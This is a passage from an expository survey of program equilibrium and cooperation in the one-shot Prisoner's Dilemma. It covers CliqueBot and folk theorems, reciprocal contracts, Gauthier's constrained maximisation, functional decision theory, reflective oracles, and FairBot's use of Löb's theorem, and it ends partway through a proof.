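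### Program equilibria need not be fair

Suppose Row cooperates with probability x and Column with probability y. The expected payoffs simplify to

U₁ = 1 + 2y − x and U₂ = 1 + 2x − y.

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If the players cooperate with probabilities x and y, both get at least 1, the payoff from mutual defection, when x ≤ 2y and y ≤ 2x. A program equilibrium can therefore sustain any pair of probabilities in which neither player cooperates more than twice as often as the other.

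The players might agree that Row always cooperates and Column defects with probability 0.4. Both submit the same program, which defects if the two texts differ. If the texts match, the program cooperates when it plays for Row, and cooperates with probability 0.6 when it plays for Column. Row's expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, and Column's is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4.

Column gets twice as much as Row, although the game is symmetric and both players submitted the same text. Row would prefer both players to have submitted CliqueBot. But if only Row switches to CliqueBot, the two texts differ and both programs defect, so Row gets 1. Row can get at most 1.2 against the program Column submitted.

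| Row cooperates with probability | Column cooperates with probability | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Can programs sustain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | Yes, but Row gains nothing over mutual defection |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.6 | No, Row would switch to always-defect |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

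On a graph of the two players' payoffs, the sustainable outcomes fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (1, 2.5), (2, 2) and (2.5, 1). The folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible when players can read each other's code, but it does not determine which point in this region they will reach.

### Commitment devices and joint lotteries

Tennenholtz's theorem covers only payoffs that players can get by randomising independently. With the payoffs used here, this restriction excludes nothing, because each player's expected payoff depends only on the probability that each player cooperates, not on whether their choices are correlated.

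With other payoffs, being able to coordinate by a shared coin toss can matter a great deal. For example, if the temptation payoff is 10, superrational players randomise independently and expect about 3.3 each. If they could toss a coin to decide which one defects while the other cooperates, each would expect 5.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, show how two players can reach such outcomes without a mediator to toss the coin. One of their examples is a contract between two people who both want custody of a child. The same contract can be applied to the dilemma with a temptation payoff of 10. Each player submits the contract and a number, 1 or 2. If the numbers match, Row defects and Column cooperates. If they differ, Row cooperates and Column defects. If the players submit different contracts, both defect.

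If either player picks 1 or 2 with equal probability, the numbers match half the time whatever the other picks. Neither player can change these odds alone, so each expects 5, and submitting a different contract yields at most 1. For lotteries with other odds, each player submits a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum determines the pair of acts. With this method, Kalai and colleagues prove a folk theorem for every finite two-player game that includes all individually rational payoffs from correlated acts.

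Their model replaces programs with *commitment devices*. A device specifies which act to play against each device the opponent might choose. It can be a computer program, an agent or a newspaper advertisement. The devices are voluntary, since each player can instead choose an act without committing, and the opponent's device cannot respond to which act that player chose.

In another of their examples, the two sides of a divorce settlement face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types. A flexible lawyer is in effect a CliqueBot that recognises a type of person instead of a program's text.

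If players can only hire one of these two types of lawyer or go without one, hiring a flexible lawyer does at least as well as either alternative, whatever the other side does. In the full program game, CliqueBot sometimes does worse than an alternative. For example, against a program that cooperates only with always-cooperate, CliqueBot gets 1 and always-cooperate gets 2. The case for CliqueBot therefore depends on expecting the opponent to submit it too.

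### Contracts that refer to each other

Peters and Szentes reach similar results using contracts. In one of their examples, a state wants to exempt another state's residents from its income tax, provided that the other state does the same in return. The first state cannot offer this exemption on the condition that the other state exempts the first state's residents unconditionally, because once the other state had done so, the first would do better to tax the other state's residents. Each state therefore needs a "reciprocal" law, which exempts the residents of states that have a reciprocal law, but this definition seems circular.

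One could add "reciprocal contract" to the list of permitted contracts and stipulate that two of them lead to mutual exemption. Peters and Szentes object that this restricts the available contracts to get the desired outcome. They instead allow every contract that players can define in a formal language that includes arithmetic. The quining construction then shows that this language already contains a reciprocal contract. Their method also covers pairs of different contracts that refer to each other, for cases where the two sides are supposed to act differently.

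The published version by Peters and Szentes (2012) also covers games in which players have private information. It describes exactly which outcomes these contracts can support when players do not randomise over them. If nobody has private information, the result is a folk theorem. Otherwise, the contracts can generally support fewer outcomes than a central designer could by setting the rules for everyone. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, contrast this approach with several other papers on conditional contracts, which avoid an infinite regress by restricting which contracts players may choose.

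### One extra space

In practice, CliqueBot can fail to cooperate because of trivial differences in code. If Column's copy contains one extra space that has no effect on how the program runs, both programs detect a difference and defect. Howard recognized this problem, noting that adding spaces to a program's code produces a different "type" of player.

CliqueBot defects against every program whose text differs from its own. This makes the equilibrium strict, but it also means that CliqueBot defects against programs that would have cooperated. Each way of writing the program gives a separate cooperative equilibrium, so players who choose simultaneously and without consulting each other must pick the same version to cooperate. If there are N equally natural versions and each player picks one at random, they match with probability 1/N, and each player's expected payoff is 1 + 1/N. With ten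 versions, that is 1.1, barely more than the payoff of 1 from mutual defection.

The folk theorem makes coordination harder still, because the players must also agree on which outcome to sustain. If Row submits CliqueBot and Column submits the program that gives Column 2.4, both defect. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a property sale in which an estate agent keeps a large stock of contracts and the sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two choosing the same contract without communication, but fairly likely if they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding.

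A program could ignore differences that have no effect, such as extra spaces, and cooperate with any program whose code otherwise matches its own. Nakayama generalises this idea with a "kinship-recognizing program", which extends Howard's program to recognise similar programs as well as exact copies. Its definition is self-referential because it must recognise the opponent as a kinship-recognising program too. Nakayama proves that such a program exists using a fixed-point theorem from computability theory. This allows more programs to cooperate, but the opponent must still belong to the same group.

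A more ambitious approach is to ignore the other program's text and cooperate with any program that behaves in the same way. Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that a general test for this is impossible, because no algorithm can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they always produce the same output from the same input. Such a test would also be stricter than necessary, since Row only needs Column's program to cooperate in this game, not to treat every possible opponent as Row's own program would.

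### "I will cooperate if and only if you do"

The natural fix is therefore to make cooperation depend on the opponent's act. Suppose each player adopts the rule "cooperate if and only if the other player cooperates". The players follow this rule if they both cooperate, but also if they both defect. They break it only if one cooperates and the other defects. The rule protects each player from cooperating with a defector, but doesn't determine whether both cooperate or both defect.

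Peters and Szentes discuss this problem for firms that promise to charge a high price if a competitor does. If two firms make this promise, both could charge the high price or both could charge a low one, so the promises don't determine payoffs, as strategies in a game must. Without definite payoffs, one cannot check whether either firm would gain by switching, and so cannot tell whether the pair of promises is an equilibrium. An outside mediator could choose between the outcomes, but the contracts were supposed to make a mediator unnecessary.

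Some pairs of rules have no consistent outcome. If Row promises to match Column's act and Column promises to do the opposite of Row's, at least one must break their promise. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise an item for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 lower than the other.

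Another difficulty is that players who choose simultaneously cannot react to each other's acts. Nigel Howard (not J. V. Howard) tried to solve this in 1971 with a hierarchy of rules. At the lowest level, a player chooses an act, and at each higher level, a player chooses a response to the opponent's rule one level down. This avoids circularity, but Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model's complexity kept it from finding many applications.

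Their own solution makes each device respond to the opponent's device, never to the act that device produces. A shop may promise to meet any price a competitor *posts*, because the posted price is part of the advertisement's text. Both advertisements are fixed before either shop's selling price is calculated, so the calculation has a definite answer. CliqueBot avoids circularity in the same way, because it reads the opponent's text, which exists before either program has chosen an act.

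The program that runs its opponent and copies the result follows the circular rule literally, so two copies of it run each other forever and never choose a move. Later programs have the same aim but use a different condition. FairBot cooperates if it can *prove* that its opponent will, and this works against its own copy because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates without checking.

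### Coherent outcomes

Van der Hoek and colleagues keep rules about acts and study which outcomes are consistent with them. They represent each player's strategy as a decision tree with a condition on every branch. The condition may refer to any player's acts, including future ones. An outcome is *coherent* if the conditions justify every act in it. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that each player cooperates if their condition for cooperating is true and defects if it is false.

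A pair of rules can have anywhere from zero to four coherent outcomes, as the following examples show. The first letter of each outcome is Row's act.

| Row's rule | Column's rule | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate if and only if Column cooperates | Cooperate if and only if Row defects | None |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate if and only if Row cooperates | (C, C) |
| Cooperate if and only if Column cooperates | Cooperate if and only if Row cooperates | (C, C) and (D, D) |
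| Cooperate if and only if both cooperate | Defect if and only if both defect | (C, C), (D, C) and (D, D) |
| Cooperate if and only if Row cooperates | Cooperate if and only if Column cooperates | All four |

A pair of rules can have several coherent outcomes because each player's act can help to justify the other's. In the third pair, Row's cooperation makes Column's condition true and Column's cooperation makes Row's condition true, but mutual defection is equally coherent. A pair can also have no coherent outcome because the conditions can conflict, as in the first pair. Even a single rule can cause this, such as "Row cooperates if and only if Row defects."

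Unlike CliqueBot, this approach doesn't depend on how the programs are worded. Mutual cooperation remains coherent even if Column's condition is worded differently, as "it is not the case that Row fails to cooperate". But the definition of coherence doesn't mention payoffs, so whether an outcome is coherent has nothing to do with what the players want.

Van der Hoek and colleagues don't count it against their concept that there may be several coherent outcomes or none, and point out that a game may also have several Nash equilibria or none. The comparison doesn't fully answer Peters and Szentes. When a game has several Nash equilibria, we may not know which strategies the players will choose, but the strategies they choose determine the payoffs. If two players both choose to match each other's act, their choices still don't determine what they will get.

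One might try to exclude mutual defection with a more careful rule, such as "I will cooperate if and only if it is true that, if I cooperate, you cooperate". Van der Hoek and colleagues write that (C, C) and (D, D) are both still coherent outcomes when two players use this rule, but their own definitions seem to imply that only (C, C) is. They use classical logic, in which "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If Row defects, "if I cooperate, you cooperate" is therefore true, and the rule requires Row to cooperate. So defecting is never coherent for Row, and only (C, C) remains. Against a player who always defects, however, there is no coherent outcome, because Row's cooperation is not coherent either.

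Even finding out whether a set of rules has a coherent outcome can be hard, although a proposed outcome can be checked quickly by testing each condition. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that this problem is *NP-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Their proof turns a logical formula into a game with one player for each variable and one more player, whose rule can be satisfied only if the others' acts make the formula true. Two players who each act once have only four outcomes to check, so the difficulty arises in games with many players or rounds.

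They also show that there is exactly one coherent outcome if the players' decisions do not depend on each other in a circle. One can then settle the decisions that depend on nothing else, then those that depend only on settled decisions, and so on. Rules that refer only to past acts always meet this condition, so conditional strategies such as tit-for-tat cause no such trouble in a repeated game.

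In a single play of the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the condition rules out mutual cooperation as an equilibrium. If the two decisions do not depend on each other in a circle, at least one player acts the same way whatever the other does. If that player defects, there is no mutual cooperation, and if that player cooperates, the other can get 3 by switching to a rule that always defects.

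## Whether a rational agent would keep a conditional procedure

A player who submits CliqueBot can't overrule it afterwards, but a person who follows the same procedure without submitting a program can. Suppose Row's policy is to cooperate only with people who reason as Row does, and Row sees that Column is one of them and correctly expects Column to cooperate. Row could still defect and get 3. If a rational agent would always defect here, conditional cooperation would be possible only for programs and for people who overlook the chance to defect.

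A decision procedure is *reflectively stable* if an owner who knows how the other player's choice depends on the procedure would not want to replace it. In the program game, two programs form a program equilibrium exactly when each is reflectively stable against the other. Reflective stability is different from John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which a person's general principles fit their judgements about particular cases.

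A procedure can be stable against one opponent but not another. Always-defect is stable against itself, but an owner whose always-defect program faced CliqueBot would want to replace it with CliqueBot, to get a payoff of 2 instead of 1.

### Two ways to count the gain from defecting

Start from mutual cooperation between two players who each cooperate only with their own kind, and let Row consider defecting.

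| What stays fixed | Outcome if Row defects | Row's payoff | Change for Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column's act | (D, C) | 3 | +1 |
| Column's procedure | (D, D) | 1 | −1 |

In the first comparison, Column cooperates whatever Row does. The dominance argument and the definition of a Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma both rely on this comparison. In the second, Column's way of deciding stays the same, but Column acts differently because it is responding to a different Row. The definition of a program equilibrium relies on this comparison. Both calculations are correct, but philosophers disagree about which one Row should use.

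The blog post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the disagreement to the instruction to "assume the other player's decision is set", and illustrates this with a choice between a red voucher and a blue one. Carol pays $10 for any voucher if you chose blue and $1 if you did not, plus $5 for a red voucher, so blue is worth $10 and red $6. Dave offers the same amounts, but he decides between the $10 and the $1 by calculating, from the state of the universe a day earlier, whether you were going to choose blue. Red is worth $5 more if Dave's decision is held fixed, but blue is worth $4 more if his method is held fixed, as with Carol.

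The post treats the two offers as equivalent, but a causal decision theorist takes blue from Carol and red from Dave, because a choice made today can affect Carol's payment but not the state of the universe yesterday. The program game is like Carol's offer because the players choose their programs before either program acts. Without programs, Row may have to choose after Column has formed a view of Row, which is closer to Dave's offer.

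### Constrained maximisation

The best-known philosophical argument for the second comparison is David Gauthier's, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that self-interested people in Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, where everyone may use force against everyone else, could rationally keep an agreement to stop using it. Mintoff examines the argument in detail in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993).

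Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A *straightforward maximiser* always performs the act with the highest expected payoff. A *constrained maximiser* considers how likely the other player is to cooperate. It cooperates if doing so has a higher expected payoff than mutual defection, and otherwise defects. Suppose everyone can recognise everyone else's disposition. Someone choosing which kind of agent to be, before any dilemma arises, can then reason as follows.

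1. Others will defect against a straightforward maximiser, who therefore gets 1.
2. A constrained maximiser gets 2 from meeting another constrained maximiser, and 1 from meeting a straightforward one.
3. If a fraction r of the population are constrained maximisers, a constrained maximiser expects 2r + (1 − r) = 1 + r.
4. This is more than 1 unless r is zero, so it is better to be a constrained maximiser.

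Critics object that this argument treats r as a fixed fact about the environment. Gauthier distinguishes *parametric* choice, in which only the chooser's own behaviour varies, from *strategic* choice, in which each person must take account of everyone else's choices. It seems inconsistent to treat choosing an act as strategic but choosing a disposition as parametric. Gauthier says that the choice of a disposition is only a device for showing which disposition has the highest payoff, but Mintoff finds that the same inconsistency reappears when one asks which disposition is best to have.

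Any equilibrium argument holds something about the other player fixed, so the objection does not necessarily defeat Gauthier's argument, but it does limit what the argument can establish. Gauthier can explain why someone would remain a constrained maximiser among others, but not how the others became constrained maximisers, since there is nothing to gain from being one when r is zero.

The comparison also covers only two dispositions. If some people always cooperate, a constrained maximiser gets 2 from each of them, while someone who exploited them but cooperated with constrained maximisers would get 3 from each. Constrained maximisation beats straightforward maximisation under Gauthier's assumptions, but another disposition might beat both.

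### When players can be read only in part

Gauthier gives a second argument for *translucent* players, whose dispositions others can often recognise but not always. Let m be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let e be the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for an ally, cooperates, and gets 0. In every other meeting, both players defect. With the payoffs used here,

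- a constrained maximiser expects r(1 + m) + (1 − r)(1 − e) = 1 + rm − (1 − r)e;
- a straightforward maximiser expects r(1 + 2e) + (1 − r) = 1 + 2re.

Constrained maximisation is better when rm exceeds (1 + r)e, or

m / e > 1 + 1/r.

| Fraction of constrained maximisers, r | m must be more than this multiple of e |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 11 |

Even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, they must recognise each other more than twice as often as a straightforward maximiser fools them in order to do better than straightforward maximisers. Successful exploitation earns 2 more than mutual defection, while mutual cooperation earns only 1 more. If constrained maximisers are rare, they need to be very good at telling the two types apart, since most of the people they meet would exploit them.

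### Waiting for the other to go first

Gauthier's definition of constrained maximisers does not guarantee that two of them who recognise each other will cooperate, though he assumes they will. Each will cooperate only if they expect the other to, so the two may both cooperate or both defect, like the two firms that each promise to charge a high price if the other does. Mintoff describes each as waiting for the other to make the first move.

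One solution is to define constrained maximisers as people who cooperate with all and only constrained maximisers. Two of them would then cooperate, but Mintoff rejects the definition as circular, because nobody could understand the term without already knowing what it meant. Programs can avoid this circularity. CliqueBot cooperates with all and only copies of itself, and the quining construction makes this rule well defined. But CliqueBot recognises copies by their exact text, and two people who would both keep an agreement have no text in common.

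Richmond Campbell proposed identifying constrained maximisers by some independent property. Constrained maximisers would have this property and would cooperate with anyone they believed to have it. Mintoff considers a property close to the one Campbell suggested, which is that a person would cooperate if they moved second and had seen the other player cooperate. His counterexample is a person who is trustworthy but not trusting. This person has the property because they would never exploit anyone who had already cooperated, but they defect when both players move at once because they fear exploitation. A constrained maximiser would have to cooperate with them while knowing that the other person was about to defect.

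### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen reached a conclusion similar to Gauthier's by considering plans that take time to carry out. *Parfit's hitchhiker* illustrates his idea. A driver offers a traveller dying in the desert a lift to town in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but can tell with 99% accuracy whether a promise is honest. Being left behind would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1 million. Once in town, the traveller has nothing to gain by paying.

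In McClennen's terms, a *sophisticated* chooser rules out any plan they foresee abandoning. A sophisticated traveller expects not to pay, so they cannot honestly promise to, and the driver will probably leave them behind. A *resolute* chooser carries out a plan because they adopted it, unless something unforeseen happens. Counting both the payment and the driver's errors, the resolute traveller's expected loss is $10,990 and the sophisticated traveller's is $990,000.

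In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two resolute players who know each other to be resolute can plan to cooperate and then do so. McClennen argues that resoluteness is rational because resolute people do better by their own standards than sophisticated people, who have to give up good plans or spend resources on binding themselves. Spohn's account of decision requires a similar refusal to reconsider, but he treats it as part of what it means to have decided, while McClennen defends it as a reasonable way to treat one's plans.

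### Timeless and functional decision theory

Gauthier and McClennen both justify an act by something the agent had reason to adopt earlier. Gary Drescher, in *Good and Real* (2006), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), looked for a way to justify cooperation at the moment of choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) developed these ideas into a theory that treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent asks which output would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everything else that depends on that function's output.

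In their version of the dilemma, psychological twins each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A functional decision theorist cooperates, reasoning that both twins are computing the same function and that its output determines both choices.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the twins' acts *subjunctive dependence*, and explain it using calculators. Two working calculators will show the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and if one had been a different colour, the other would still have been pink. A functional decision theorist takes the first kind of link into account and ignores the second. Such an agent therefore doesn't pay in the XOR blackmail case, because whether a house has termites does not depend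 on any function that the homeowner computes.

According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), functional decision theory differs from causal decision theory in that the agent chooses a rule instead of a single act, and counts logical consequences as well as physical ones. Choosing a rule alone would not make twins cooperate, because one twin's rule has no physical effect on the other's. A functional decision theorist cooperates with a twin because they treat the twin's rule as a logical consequence of their own. However, *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that they defect against a causal decision theorist, who does not share their decision function.

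Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the theory has a gap. An agent who will cooperate has to consider what would happen if the function output "defect", which is as mathematically impossible as the sum having a different answer. There is no satisfactory theory of how to reason about such cases. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproven conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. But the gap matters most for players who are similar without being identical. Whether Row should cooperate then depends on how much Column's decision would change with Row's, and the theory provides no general method for working this out.

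### Which theories recommend themselves

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use. A causal decision theorist who expects others to predict their choices in future dilemmas would do better to adopt a different theory before those predictions are made, but would keep using causal decision theory in any dilemma where the prediction had already been made. Some causal decision theorists accept this and hold that a rational agent may want to stop being rational.

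Functional decision theory, by contrast, is "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems". A problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in it, not on how the agent came to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares have no formal definition of fairness. To show why one is hard to find, they give the example of a rule that punishes anyone who acts as a functional decision theorist would. The rule refers only to acts, but a functional decision theorist always loses under it.

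Their kind of stability is weaker than stability in the program game. Suppose two functional decision theorists are programs that know they are twins but cannot check each other's code. Neither would choose to become a defector, because its twin would make the same choice. But if Row's owner secretly replaced one of them with always-defect, the other would still cooperate and Row's owner would get 3, so the owner would want to make the replacement. For the pair to be a program equilibrium, each program must also be able to detect such a replacement and respond to it.

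### Whether a good disposition justifies the act

The most direct objection to all these views is that Column's act is settled by the time Row chooses, or at least is beyond Row's influence, so defecting raises Row's payoff by 1. Kavka and Lewis allow that it can be rational to acquire a cooperative disposition, but they deny that this makes cooperating rational. Kavka cites an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a small country makes itself disposed to resist any invasion by a much larger neighbour. The disposition may deter an attack and so be worth having, although resisting an actual invasion would be irrational. Kavka thinks the same is true of constrained maximisation.

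Gauthier first replies that there is no real disagreement, because both sides recommend the same disposition and expect the same behaviour from anyone who has it. Lewis answers that they do disagree, since he thinks a person ought to have the disposition but ought not to perform the act.

Gauthier also doubts that a person can form an intention that they believe it would be irrational to carry out. Mintoff, drawing on Kavka, replies that Kavka already agrees if Gauthier means that nobody can form such an intention while remaining fully rational. If Gauthier means that nobody can form one at all, Mintoff says the claim is false, because people can deliberately expose themselves to influences that will make them less rational in the relevant way.

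Gauthier argues that a fully rational person assesses "the largest, rather than the smallest, segments of her activity", and judges single acts by the policies they belong to. Kavka grants that following plans has advantages, but he thinks a rational person also reconsiders a plan when the stakes are high and the plan can no longer achieve its purpose. For example, if a threat of nuclear retaliation fails to prevent an attack, carrying it out does enormous harm without preventing anything.

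Retaliation is a harder case for Gauthier than cooperation. Someone who carries out a failed threat ends up worse off than if they had never made it. A constrained maximiser who correctly expects cooperation gets 2, while a known straightforward maximiser would get 1. One could therefore reject retaliation and still accept cooperation, by keeping only plans that turn out better than having had no plan. This does not fully answer Kavka, because once a plan has got Column to cooperate, carrying it out achieves nothing more, just as with a failed threat.

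Yudkowsky and Soares respond by attacking the first comparison. In their example, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him the next day. Death has perfectly predicted whether he will stay or flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting in the city he chooses. The man values survival at $1 million, and someone offers to sell him a truly random coin for $1. If he lets the coin decide, Death cannot predict where he will go, so he has an even chance of surviving. Yet a causal decision theorist turns down the coin. When he evaluates each city, he treats Death's location as fixed, independent of his choice, so he acts as if he already had at least an even chance of surviving, though he knows he does not.

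Functional decision theory has awkward consequences of its own. In another of their cases, a blackmailer who predicts that her victim will pay starts a program that will cause $1 million in damage unless she receives $1,000. She doesn't start it if she predicts a refusal. A functional decision theorist refuses, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Refusing is the cheaper policy if the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment less than once in a thousand times. But a victim who is blackmailed because of such a mistake loses $1 million to save $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result but concede that it looks odd.

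If Column can read Row perfectly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, including any last-minute change of mind, Row never gets to defect against a cooperator and so cannot get the gain of 1 in the first comparison. If Row can change course without Column foreseeing it, Row can get that gain, and to justify cooperating anyway would need Gauthier's or McClennen's argument that one should carry out a good plan even when abandoning it would bring a higher payoff.

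### Whether the game has changed

Another objection is that although programs can cooperate, they are not playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Mintoff's description of the dilemma, neither player has a way to bind themselves not to defect. Submitting CliqueBot does bind a player, provided that something guarantees that the code each player shows is the code that will run. Otherwise, Row could show CliqueBot, run always-defect, and get 3. Column would foresee this and ignore the code.

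The objection is correct. The equilibrium between two copies of CliqueBot does not show that cooperating is rational in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. A causal decision theorist can accept every theorem about program equilibrium, submit CliqueBot when they expect the other player to do the same, and defect whenever there are no programs to submit.

However, guaranteeing that the displayed code will run changes the game less than a court would by penalising defection. The guarantee applies equally to every program, including always-defect, and adds only a reliable connection between the procedure one player sees and the act the other performs. How far the results carry over to other situations depends on how reliable that connection is, and it is much more reliable for a fixed piece of software than for a person who can change their mind.

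### Perfect prediction can still lead to defection

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) constructs agents that predict each other perfectly and still defect, so perfect mutual prediction is not enough to make two rational players cooperate.

Two programs that run each other can get stuck in an endless loop, but perfect prediction also faces a logical obstacle. In the game of *matching pennies*, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they choose different sides. If each player could foresee the other's definite choice, one of them would always want to switch.

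A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that programs can consult about programs that consult the same device. It answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability greater than x?" The oracle answers yes if so and no if the probability is smaller. If the probability is exactly x, it may answer at random. This avoids a paradox when a program asks whether it will output 1 more than half the time and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so either answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can meet these conditions for every such question at once.

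Their agents use causal decision theory and consult the oracle to learn which act has the higher expected payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let 1 stand for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and divide all payoffs by 3 so that they lie between 0 and 1. Row's agent then works as follows.

1. Cooperating yields 1 less than defecting whatever Column does, or 1/3 less on this scale.
2. The agent describes a coin that comes up 1 with probability one half plus half the advantage of cooperating. Here that is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3.
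3. It asks the oracle whether the coin comes up 1 more than half the time. The answer is no, so the agent defects.

Column's agent does the same. Each has a perfect prediction of the other, but no prediction could have changed its act. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game results from some reflective oracle. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so these agents defect under every reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct players who reach an approximate Nash equilibrium even when they must learn which game they are playing.

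Agents that predict their own acts as well as other agents' can behave differently. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, such agents treat their own act as evidence about what similar agents will do. In one example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma many times but care only about the current round, so each round is in effect one-shot. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each starts with a probability α that it is, and otherwise assumes that the other's strategy is drawn independently from the same range of strategies.

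The agents always act alike, so each round is evidence that they are copies. They defect until the probability that they are copies exceeds 1/2, and then cooperate in every later round. The threshold for cooperation was also 1/2 in Binmore's mixed population of twins and others. For example, suppose α is 0.1 and each round of mutual defection halves the share of strategies that would have defected so far. The agents would then defect four times before starting to cooperate. If α is too small, they defect forever, because their play would look the same as that of two independent players who always defect. If neither agent's beliefs link its own acts to the other's, the result is again a Nash equilibrium.

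As in Spohn's dependency equilibria, each agent cooperates because it believes that if it defected, the other would be defecting too. Once they always cooperate, they never test this belief. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) notes that in this kind of equilibrium, beliefs about acts that the agents never perform need not be accurate. Neither agent can observe the other's current act before choosing, so if Row's owner made Row's agent defect in one round, Column's agent would still cooperate in that round, and Row would get 3.

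A rule that makes each act depend on the other agent's procedure prevents this. For example, each agent can use a reflective oracle to cooperate with the same probability as its opponent. When two such agents meet, any shared probability is consistent, including 0, so mutual cooperation also requires the oracle to select probability 1. If it does, each agent gets 2, and neither owner has reason to replace their agent. If a replacement cooperated with probability x, its opponent would too, and the replacement's expected payoff would be 1 + x, which is at most 2. These agents predict their opponents no better than the agents that always defect do.

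## Cooperation through proof

If two players each promise to match the other's action, they keep their promises whether both cooperate or both defect. When two copies of the program *FairBot* play each other, only one outcome is possible. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished 2012 draft that two FairBots cooperate. His proof uses Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reproduces the proof and develops a general theory of such programs.

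### Proofs about programs

A formal system consists of a precise language, some axioms and some rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A computer can therefore check any proposed proof. It can also search for a proof of a given sentence by checking all possible texts in order.

*Peano Arithmetic*, or PA, is the standard formal system for the whole numbers. Its axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA's sentences are only about numbers, but a Gödel coding assigns a number to every text, including programs. Each step of a computation then corresponds to arithmetic on these numbers, so "Program p outputs C when its input is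 q" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic. If p does output C on that input, PA can prove the sentence by retracing the computation.

Proofs are texts too, so they also have numbers. Write □φ for the arithmetical sentence "some number encodes a PA proof of φ", and PA ⊢ φ for the claim that PA proves φ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, stresses the difference between the two. PA ⊢ φ is something we assert about PA from outside, while □φ is a sentence that PA itself can use in a proof. Three facts connect them, which *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) presents as the basis of the logic of provability:

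- *Checking.* If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ, because PA can carry out the check that a given proof is valid.
- *Combining.* PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Joining a proof of "if φ, then ψ" to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
- *Checking from inside.* PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. PA can prove that whatever has a proof also has a proof that it has one.

### Löb's theorem

Anyone who trusts PA believes that □φ → φ is true for every sentence φ, since this only says that φ is true if PA proves it. One might expect PA to prove all of these sentences. M. H. Löb showed in 1955 that it proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ:

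If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

Suppose φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA does not prove 0 = 1, or equivalently that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved this claim, it would also prove 0 = 1. As Levine points out, this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

Löb was answering the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked whether PA proves a sentence that asserts its own provability in PA. Such a sentence is true if PA proves it and false if PA does not, and neither possibility looks contradictory. But PA can prove that the sentence is true if it is provable, because the sentence asserts only that it is provable. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves the sentence.

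The proof of Löb's theorem uses a different self-referring sentence, ψ, which is "If this sentence is provable, then φ". The quining construction that lets a program refer to its own code also produces ψ. The proof assumes that PA ⊢ □φ → φ.

1. Suppose that ψ had a proof. By checking from inside, □ψ would then have a proof as well.
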